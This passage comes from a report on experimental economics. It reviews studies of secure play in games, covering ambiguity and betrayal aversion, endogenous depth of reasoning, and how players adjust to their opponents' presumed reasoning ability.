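| **Stag hunt** | 73, 11, 41 | 51, 12, 62 | −6.5 points |
| **Entry game** | 26, 7, 92 | 51, 4, 70 | +21.4 points |

The counts cover the 125 people left after Bruttel and colleagues dropped many others for inconsistent answers, such as asking more for the action they had rejected than for the one they had chosen. The medians for the two games kept the same signs when nearly everyone was included.

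The typical person did not dislike depending on another player as such in either game. In the stag hunt they were mildly pessimistic, by 6.5 points. The same pessimism in the reliance game would raise the threshold in version 2 from 57.1 to 63.6 per cent, which would change few decisions. In version 1, though, it would lead even an A who was certain of r to choose L, because A would give r a weight of only 93.5 per cent.

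The optimism in the entry game is harder to interpret. According to the payoff table, 101 of 126 people chose the safer action. Against that population the riskier action would have averaged about €21 and the safer one €16. At least 67 of the 92 optimists must have chosen the safer action, and for them optimism means giving extra weight to the other player taking the riskier one. That weight makes their own riskier action look worse, so this "optimism" favours security. The selection of participants may also have inflated it. Everyone left in the sample priced their chosen action at least as high as the other one, so anyone whose stated beliefs favoured the other action counts as an optimist automatically. (These calculations and the point about selection are original.)

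The evidence that people dislike depending on others is stronger in games where one player is at another's mercy. Bruttel and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ben Greiner compared games where a second player could reject the first player's proposed split of a sum with games where the second player couldn't. People gave up a lot of money to avoid depending on their partners, although they thought the partners would very likely decide in their favour. Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser studied a trust game in which the second mover was either a person or a lottery. People were reluctant to depend on the person, which Bohnet and Zeckhauser called betrayal aversion.

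These games resemble the reliance game more closely than the stag hunt does, because the second player's best choice is obvious and the first player is worse off if the second doesn't make it. Bruttel and colleagues argue that Beard and Beil's results are hard to explain unless people dislike depending on others. This claim is too strong for Beard and Beil's first game, where a 4 per cent chance that B won't make the best choice is enough to justify taking the sure payoff.

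### How many players dislike unknown odds

If aversion to ambiguity, or unknown odds, explained most secure play, most players should have it. Ivanov (2011), in *Attitudes to ambiguity in one-shot normal-form games*, classified people by their choices in games they played once. In the main treatment, 22 per cent were averse to ambiguity, 46 per cent were neutral and 32 per cent were fond of it. Ivanov used people's stated beliefs to separate ambiguity from risk, but did not pay them for accuracy.

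Calford (2017), in *Uncertainty Aversion in Game Theory*, avoided stated beliefs altogether. Participants at the University of British Columbia first revealed their attitude to ambiguity by choosing between $30.10 for a red ball from an urn with an unknown mix of colours and $30 for a red ball from an urn that was half red. They revealed their attitude to risk by choosing between a sure $15 and two gambles. Then they played this game, in Canadian dollars:

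| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 25, 20 | 14, 12 |
| **Middle** | 14, 20 | 25, 12 |
| **Bottom** | 18, 12 | 18, 22 |

Bottom guarantees 18, but whatever probability the row player assigns to Left, at least one of Top and Middle has an expected payoff of 19.50 or more. Bottom is therefore never a best reply for a row player who is neutral towards both risk and ambiguity. A column player who expects such an opponent chooses Left, and a row player who foresees that chooses Top. If the row player is averse enough to risk or ambiguity, Bottom becomes a reasonable choice, and then every action in the game is rationalizable.

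Of the 116 people Calford analysed, 35 per cent were ambiguity-averse. The table shows how many chose Top:

| | Neutral to ambiguity | Averse to ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk aversion** | 74% of 57 | 58% of 19 |
| **High risk aversion** | 61% of 18 | 41% of 22 |

Both attitudes seem to matter about equally, but only the gap between 74 and 41 per cent is clearly more than chance. The two also tend to occur together, so an experimenter who measures only one will credit it with some of the other's effect.

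The top left cell is the most informative because the people in it had answered every comprehension question correctly and shown neither kind of caution, yet 26 per cent of them avoided Top. By this report's own calculation, if everyone had behaved as they did, about seven tenths of the choices of Middle and Bottom would remain, though some of those were choices of Middle, which isn't safe. Calford suggests that some people may be comfortable with uncertainty about an urn but not about another person.

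Other evidence fits that suggestion. Pulford and Colman (2007) found that people generally preferred a game against an opponent whose odds they knew to an equivalent game against one of several unknown types. In *An Experimental Study on the Effect of Ambiguity in a Coordination Game*, Kelsey and le Roux (2014) added a safe option to a coordination game. Players chose it quite often, although it was not part of any equilibrium. Calford reports that Kelsey and le Roux also found more ambiguity aversion in games than in bets on an urn.

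The share of people found to be ambiguity-averse depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Calford reports that it ranged from 47 to 78 per cent in earlier experiments with two urns, and from 8 to 79 per cent in those with one urn and three colours. Charness, Karni and Levin (2013), in *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, found that a large majority were ambiguity-neutral when they bet on events of their own choosing.

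Most of these experiments pay for one randomly chosen decision, which can hide the aversion. Suppose someone bets on red from the unknown urn in one decision and on black in another, and a coin toss determines which one counts. The overall chance of winning is then exactly one half, whatever the mix of colours, so the two bets together carry no ambiguity. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, estimate that about half of the ambiguity-averse people in their experiment combined their decisions in this way. Other experimenters may therefore classify some ambiguity-averse people as neutral.

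Caution can also affect players who aren't cautious themselves. Calford had a second group play as column players, each against someone from the first group whose earlier choices about risk and ambiguity they had seen. Right is the better reply if the chance of Bottom is above 44 per cent. Every column player chose Left when the opponent had shown neither kind of aversion, compared with 92 per cent when the opponent was averse only to ambiguity, 56 per cent when averse only to risk, and 30 per cent when averse to both. Ambiguity aversion alone had a larger effect when it was the only thing the column players knew about, with 67 per cent choosing Left against an ambiguity-averse opponent and 96 per cent against a neutral one.

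## Whether secure play changes with the opponent's reasoning depth

Calford's column players chose differently once they had seen how cautious their opponents were. If people choose secure actions because they doubt how far others reason, they should also choose differently once they learn how well the opponent reasons. Several experimenters have varied that information. Some of their games have a secure action, so we can count how often players choose it. In the others no action guarantees anything, so the results show only whether people adjust their play to the opponent's reasoning.

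### A game with a sure 20

Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11-20 Money Request Game*, had two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20. Players receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Asking for 20 guarantees 20. Asking for 19 pays 39 if the other player asks for 20 and 19 otherwise, so its average payoff is above 20 if the chance that the other player asks for 20 is above 5 per cent. Asking for 18 has an average payoff above 20 if the chance that the other player asks for 19 is above 10 per cent, and asking for 17 does if the chance that the other player asks for 18 is above 15 per cent.

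In equilibrium, every number from 15 to 20 must give the same expected payoff. Players therefore ask for 20 with a probability of 5 per cent, 19 with 10, 18 with 15, 17 with 20, and 16 and 15 with 25 each. Their expected payoff is 20, the same amount a player can guarantee, so the game is unprofitable and Harsanyi's advice would be to ask for 20.

Only about 6 per cent of Arad and Rubinstein's participants asked for 20. Around three quarters asked for 17, 18 or 19, and each of those requests earned more than 20 on average against the other participants' choices. Even those who asked for 20 may not have been cautious, since 20 is also the natural choice for someone who overlooks the bonus.

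The participants had good reason for doubt, because they couldn't know whether the other player would ask for 20, 19 or 18. But doubt alone doesn't produce secure play when playing safe means giving up so much possible gain. A player who asks for 19 risks one shekel for a chance of 20 more. Someone who expected the other to ask for 20, but didn't trust that expectation, would have to put more than 95 per cent of the weight on the worst case to prefer the sure 20.

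Playing safe meant giving up less in Wang and colleagues' game with a row of boxes, where many students looked for a safe payoff. A player who takes the box with 11 instead of the sure 20 next to it risks ending up with 9 less, and does better on average only if the opponent is more than 45 per cent likely to take the 20.

### How far it pays to think

The level-k model takes each player's depth of reasoning as given. *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014) instead treats depth as the result of costs and benefits. Each further step of reasoning has a cost, which depends on the player's ability, and a value, which depends on the game's payoffs. The player stops before the first step whose cost exceeds its value.

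That stopping point limits how deeply the player can play, but she may play less deeply. If she thinks the opponent stopped earlier, she best-replies to the action at which the opponent stopped. If she thinks the opponent is at least as able as she is, she plays at her own limit, because she can't work out any further steps. Unlike the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, this one lets a player believe that the opponent reasons further than she does.

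Alaoui, Janezic and Penta (2022), in *Coordination and Sophistication*, define the value of step $k$ as the most the player could gain by giving up the action that looks best so far:

$$v_i(k)=\max_{a_j}\left[u_i(BR_i(a_j),a_j)-u_i(a_i^{k-1},a_j)\right]$$

Here $a_i^{k-1}$ is the action the player favours after $k-1$ steps, and $BR_i(a_j)$ is the best reply to the opponent's action $a_j$.

The formula suggests another reason for secure play in the reliance game (the numbers are an original calculation). An A who currently favours L can gain at most 0.25 from thinking further in version 1 and 1.50 in version 2. An A who currently favours R could gain 6.75 in version 1 and 2.00 in version 2. Reasoning is therefore more likely to stop at L than at R, especially in version 1. Ignoring the opponent would then be sensible, because working out what B will do would gain A little. But when B was a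 computer, As chose L equally often in both versions, although an A who favoured L could gain six times as much from thinking further in version 2.

Deeper reasoning can lead players toward the secure action. In the traveler's dilemma, a player who intends to claim 299 cents can gain at most 9 cents by reasoning further when the penalty is 5 cents, and 359 cents when it is 180 cents. The larger penalty gives players much more reason to continue, and each step brings them closer to the secure claim of 180 cents. Alaoui and Penta fit a single parameter of their model to one of Goeree and Holt's games, use it to predict the others, and report a close match.

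### Opponents with different backgrounds

Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012), in *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, manipulated what people believed about the other players' levels in a game where players try to guess two thirds of the average. Guesses depended heavily on those beliefs, so a person may be able to reason further than their guess suggests. The experiment supports the premise that play depends on beliefs about opponents' reasoning, but it doesn't measure secure play because no guess guarantees a prize.

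Alaoui and Penta varied the opponent in a modified version of the request game that gives each player 10 extra tokens if both ask for the same number. The best reply to 11 is therefore 11, and the only pure-strategy equilibrium is for both to ask for 11 and receive 21. Asking for 20 still guarantees 20. Every number guarantees only itself, so a player who reasons one step deeper and asks for one less gives up one guaranteed token.

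The participants were 120 students at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. In half the sessions, Alaoui and Penta grouped them by subject, either humanities or mathematics and science. In the other half, they grouped them by their score on a reasoning test and told students whether they had scored high or low. Each student played against both groups. The bonus for asking for exactly one less than the opponent was 20 tokens in some rounds and 80 in others, and a token was worth 5 euro cents.

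Science and humanities students both asked for lower numbers against science students than against humanities students. High and low scorers likewise both asked for lower numbers against high scorers than against low scorers. All of these groups thus gave up more security when they thought the opponent reasoned well.

Another treatment tested subjects' beliefs about their opponents' beliefs. For example, a science student played against a number that a humanities student had chosen when facing another humanities student. Science students and high scorers asked for higher numbers than when they faced the other group directly, so they seem to have expected those opponents to reason less deeply about each other. Humanities students and low scorers played about the same in both cases, as the model predicts for people who are at the limit of their own reasoning.

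Raising the bonus to 80 led both groups to ask for lower numbers against every kind of opponent. Alaoui and Penta take this as evidence that people think harder when more is at stake, but ordinary expected payoffs could also explain it. Suppose a player thinks the opponent will ask for 20, 19, 18 or 17 with probabilities of 30, 35, 25 and 10 per cent. With the smaller bonus, asking for 19 earns 28.5 on average and asking for 18 earns 27.5. With the larger bonus, 19 earns 46.5 and 18 earns 48.5, so the player switches from 19 to 18 without thinking any further.

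### Limited ability or doubt about others

Alaoui and Penta (2017), in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, gave 80 of the students a short tutorial to find out whether people stop reasoning because they can't go further or because they expect others to stop. The tutorial explained how perfectly rational players would arrive at 11, but not how people actually play. The students then faced the same kinds of opponents as before, who had not had the tutorial. A student who had been asking for 18 only because she expected others to ask for 19 had no reason to change her request.

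| Student's group | Opponent's group | Change in average request after the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| **Science or high score** | Same | −0.71 |
| **Science or high score** | Humanities or low score | −0.32 |
| **Humanities or low score** | Same | −0.85 |
| **Humanities or low score** | Science or high score | −1.92 |

The largest change was among students facing opponents they considered better at reasoning, which is where their own limits should matter most. The smallest change was among those who thought they had the advantage. (Alaoui and Penta describe that change as significant in one passage and not significant in another.)

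A second experiment suggests that the tutorial changed students' ability but not their beliefs about whether others knew the argument. Sixty other students played without labels describing their opponents, and the tutorial made no significant difference to their requests. They apparently assumed that they could reason further than a typical opponent, and chose accordingly.

When both players had taken the tutorial and knew it, about half asked for 11. Leaving aside ties at 20, asking for 11 has a higher expected payoff than the guaranteed 20 only if the chance that the opponent asks for 11, plus twice the chance that the opponent asks for 12, is above 90 per cent. With half the players asking for 11, about a fifth would have had to ask for 12 to meet this condition. Many students therefore gave up a guarantee only one token below the equilibrium payoff, although they had little room for doubt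 about whether the others had understood the tutorial.

The unlabelled students also played with unequal incentives. When a student's own bonus was 80 but the opponent's number came from a game with a bonus of 20 for both players, requests fell, though the fall narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. Raising the opponent's bonus to 80 as well lowered requests by another 0.55 tokens. Ordinary expected payoffs can explain the first fall, but not the second without a change in beliefs, because the student's own payoffs stayed the same. These students did consider how hard the other player would think. Goeree and Holt's A players seemed to do so too, whereas Hanaki and colleagues' A players responded little when B's stake rose.

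Amanda Friedenberg, Willemien Kets and Terri Kneeland approached the question of ability differently. They used Kneeland's earlier data on ring games, in which each player's payoff depends on the choice of only one other player, whose payoff depends on the next player's choice. The last player in the chain has an action that is always best. To choose well, the second-to-last player only has to believe that the last player is rational. The player before that must also believe that the second-to-last player believes this, and so on.

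Friedenberg and colleagues count a player as reasoning about a payoff if the player's choice responds to it in any way, rational or not. Alaoui and Penta report that the study found people responding to payoffs significantly further along the chain than their apparent belief in others' rationality could explain. Limited ability therefore doesn't fully explain short reasoning in these ring games, since some people could follow the chain further but didn't trust everyone in it to be rational. The result doesn't measure secure play, but it supports the idea that doubt about others can shorten reasoning.

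### Secure actions against high and low scorers

Alaoui, Janezic and Penta observed secure actions directly. They gave students a reasoning test, then told 106 of them that they were in the high group and 43 that they were in the low group. The students then played several games against members of each group, without learning the results.

In one game, players earned nothing unless both chose the same action, and each preferred a different one. Neither action was secure, because either could pay zero. A player's preferred outcome paid 51 in one version and 70 in another, and the other outcome paid 50. When their favourite paid 51, high scorers chose it 54 per cent of the time against other high scorers and 35 per cent against low scorers. When it paid 70, they chose it 68 and 37 per cent of the time. Low scorers didn't adjust significantly. In the model, further thought is worth less to a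 player who is currently inclined towards their own favourite. High scorers expect low scorers to stop thinking at that point, so they choose the low scorers' favourite.

Two other games do have a secure action. In a stag hunt, one action always paid 30, and the other paid 50 or 70 if both players chose it and nothing otherwise. The second game resembled Chicken. A player who chose the bold action got 230 if the other was cautious and 130 if both were bold. A cautious player got 170 if both were cautious and 190 or 220, depending on the version, if the other was bold. The cautious action therefore guaranteed 170 and the bold one only 130. The table gives the percentage who took the secure action:

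| Game | High against high | High against low | Low against low | Low against high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag hunt, joint payoff 50** | 19 | 25 | 23 | 23 |
| **Stag hunt, joint payoff 70** | 14 | 19 | 12 | 26 |
| **Chicken-like game, 190** | 81 | 65 | 59 | 53 |
| **Chicken-like game, 220** | 77 | 75 | 62 | 67 |

If high scorers doubted low scorers' reasoning, they should have chosen the sure 30 more often against them in the stag hunt. They did, but only by about five percentage points in each version, which could easily be chance. The sure 30 is the better choice only if the partner's chance of cooperating is below 60 per cent in the first version or 43 per cent in the second. Cooperation was at least 74 per cent in every pairing, so even players who expected somewhat less cooperation from low scorers may have had no reason to change their choice.

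The low scorers showed the opposite pattern when the joint payoff was 70. They chose the secure action 12 per cent of the time against each other and 26 per cent against high scorers, a difference of borderline significance. Doubt about how well the opponent reasons can't explain this, since the high scorers were supposed to be the better reasoners. Perhaps the low scorers expected high scorers to distrust them.

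Alaoui and colleagues also say their model explains the high rate of cooperation when the joint payoff was only 50. They argue that further thought is worth more to a player inclined towards the sure payoff, but their formula implies the opposite at that joint payoff. A player inclined towards the sure 30 could gain at most 20 by thinking further, while one inclined to cooperate could gain 30. Their claim about the value of further thought is correct when the joint payoff is 70.

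The opponent's label mattered most in the version of the Chicken-like game where a cautious player facing a bold one gets 190. High scorers chose the secure action 81 per cent of the time against each other and 65 per cent against low scorers. Expecting low scorers to play it safe would justify being bolder against them, because in this version the bold action is better when the opponent is more than 50 per cent likely to be cautious.

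By this report's own calculation, high scorers misjudged where boldness would gain them the most, because they chose the secure action most often where it lowered their average payoff the most. Since 81 per cent of high scorers were cautious with each other, being bold against them would have averaged about 211, compared with 174 for the secure action. Low scorers facing high scorers were cautious only 53 per cent of the time, so against them boldness averaged about 183 and caution 179.

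This result doesn't support the cost-benefit model either. In this version, further thought is worth 60 whichever action a player currently favours, so the model makes no prediction. It does predict that high scorers will be bolder against low scorers in the 220 version, but the difference there was under three points.

In *Granny versus Game Theorist* (2008), Jürgen Eichberger, David Kelsey and Burkhard Schipper varied ambiguity by having participants play against a grandmother, a game theorist or other participants. If people dislike ambiguity, the participants' choices implied that they found the grandmother more ambiguous than the game theorist, and they chose more secure actions in games where ambiguity should matter more. But a participant who believes that a grandmother will probably make a mistake can also have reason to choose a secure action, even without ambiguity. The experiment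 shows that the opponent's identity matters for secure play, but it does not fully separate the effect of ambiguity from the effect of expecting the opponent to play badly.

### Opponents who can't be predicted

A player may also believe that the opponent is rational but have no idea what a rational opponent will do, perhaps because the opponent reasons further than the player can. Alaoui and Penta's model has such a player act at their own limit. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2025), in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, tested whether players would pay to avoid the situation. They compared two games, with payoffs in Canadian dollars and the participant's payoff first. In the first game, A is always the opponent's best action:

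| Predictable game | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0, 6 | 12, 3 | 11, 4 |
| **b** | 5, 15 | 13, 8 | 0, 13 |
| **c** | 12, 10 | 8, 9 | 0, 9 |

A participant who is sure the opponent is rational expects A, chooses c and values the game at exactly 12. The second game requires more reasoning:

| Reasoning game | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0, 12 | 12, 14 | 13, 12 | 11, 8 |
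| **b** | 4, 0 | 14, 0 | 0, 16 | 6, 4 |
| **c** | 10, 16 | 0, 5 | 11, 0 | 12, 0 |
| **d** | 13, 7 | 8, 11 | 6, 10 | 0, 12 |

An opponent who looks only at their own payoffs chooses C, which has both the highest maximum and the highest average. The best reply to C is a, and the opponent's best reply to a is B. The best reply to B is b, and the opponent's best reply to b is C again. Someone who reasons in steps therefore expects B or C, and can get 12 or 13 by choosing a. If the opponent is certain to choose B, b gives 14. A person who reasons this way should value the game above 12, whatever their level and however much they dislike risk.

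But A and D are also rational for an opponent who expects c or d. A participant who believes only that the opponent is rational might consider all four actions equally likely, in which case a averages 9. Much less doubt is enough to make the predictable game more attractive, since someone who expects C but gives A more than a 1 in 13 chance averages less than 12 from a.

The participants were 235 University of Toronto students, who took part online in April 2020. They chose actions in both games, and in two control games, against an undergraduate from any discipline and against a doctoral student in economics. The opponents had made their choices in earlier sessions. For each game and opponent, participants then chose between playing their chosen action and receiving a sure amount, which rose from $8 to $14 in 25-cent steps.

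In the predictable game, participants made the strategic choice, c, about 76 per cent of the time. Halevy and colleagues focused on 343 cases in which participants chose c and gave consistent valuations. In 55 per cent of these, participants valued the predictable game at least as highly as the reasoning game, which the level models rule out. The share was 64 per cent in the 197 of these cases where participants valued the predictable game at 12 to 12.25 and so seemed sure that the opponent was rational.

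The 25-cent steps in the list of sure amounts may have inflated both figures. In equilibrium the reasoning game is worth 12.13, only 13 cents more than the predictable one, and the steps are too coarse to measure that difference. In 29 cases participants valued both games at exactly 12.25. If participants slightly preferred the reasoning game in all 29, the figures would fall to 47 and 49 per cent (an original calculation), so about half the cases would still contradict the models.

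The control games kept participants' payoffs the same as in the predictable game but changed the opponent's so that the opponent no longer had an action that was always best. Participants chose c two to three times as often in the predictable game as in either control, so they were paying attention to the opponent's incentives. When Halevy and colleagues used the controls to exclude participants who might just have liked smaller games or games with a pure equilibrium, the share valuing the predictable game at least as highly remained between 49 and 54 per cent.

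Someone who reasons in steps could value the reasoning game at exactly 12 if they had an extreme dislike of unknown odds, but only one choice in the control games was consistent with a dislike that extreme. Changes in a participant's level between games can't explain the result either, as long as the level stays at 2 or above. This matters because Sotiris Georganas, Paul Healy and Roberto Weber had found that people's levels are mostly stable across similar games but not across different kinds of game.

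The participants' notes suggest that they cared about predictability. Among participants who were sure that the opponent was rational, 70 per cent of those who wrote that the opponent's choice in the predictable game was foreseeable valued that game at least as highly, compared with 53 per cent of those who didn't mention this.

The experiment measures what people will give up to face someone they can predict. This bears on secure play because a sure payoff such as L's also means A doesn't have to predict B. It isn't direct evidence about secure choices, though, because every action in both games can pay zero. Even c in the predictable game pays 12 only if the participant is right about the opponent.

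Participants did not avoid the reasoning game more often against doctoral students in economics than against undergraduates, as they should have if they avoided it for fear of an opponent who could think further than they could. Of the 144 participants who met the conditions with both opponents, about 72 per cent ranked the two games the same way against each. Another 23 preferred the reasoning game only against the doctoral student, and 18 only against the undergraduate. Even the 57 who never preferred it valued it relatively more when the opponent was a doctoral student. Many participants seem to have disliked not knowing what a rational person would do, but a more expert opponent did not increase that dislike.
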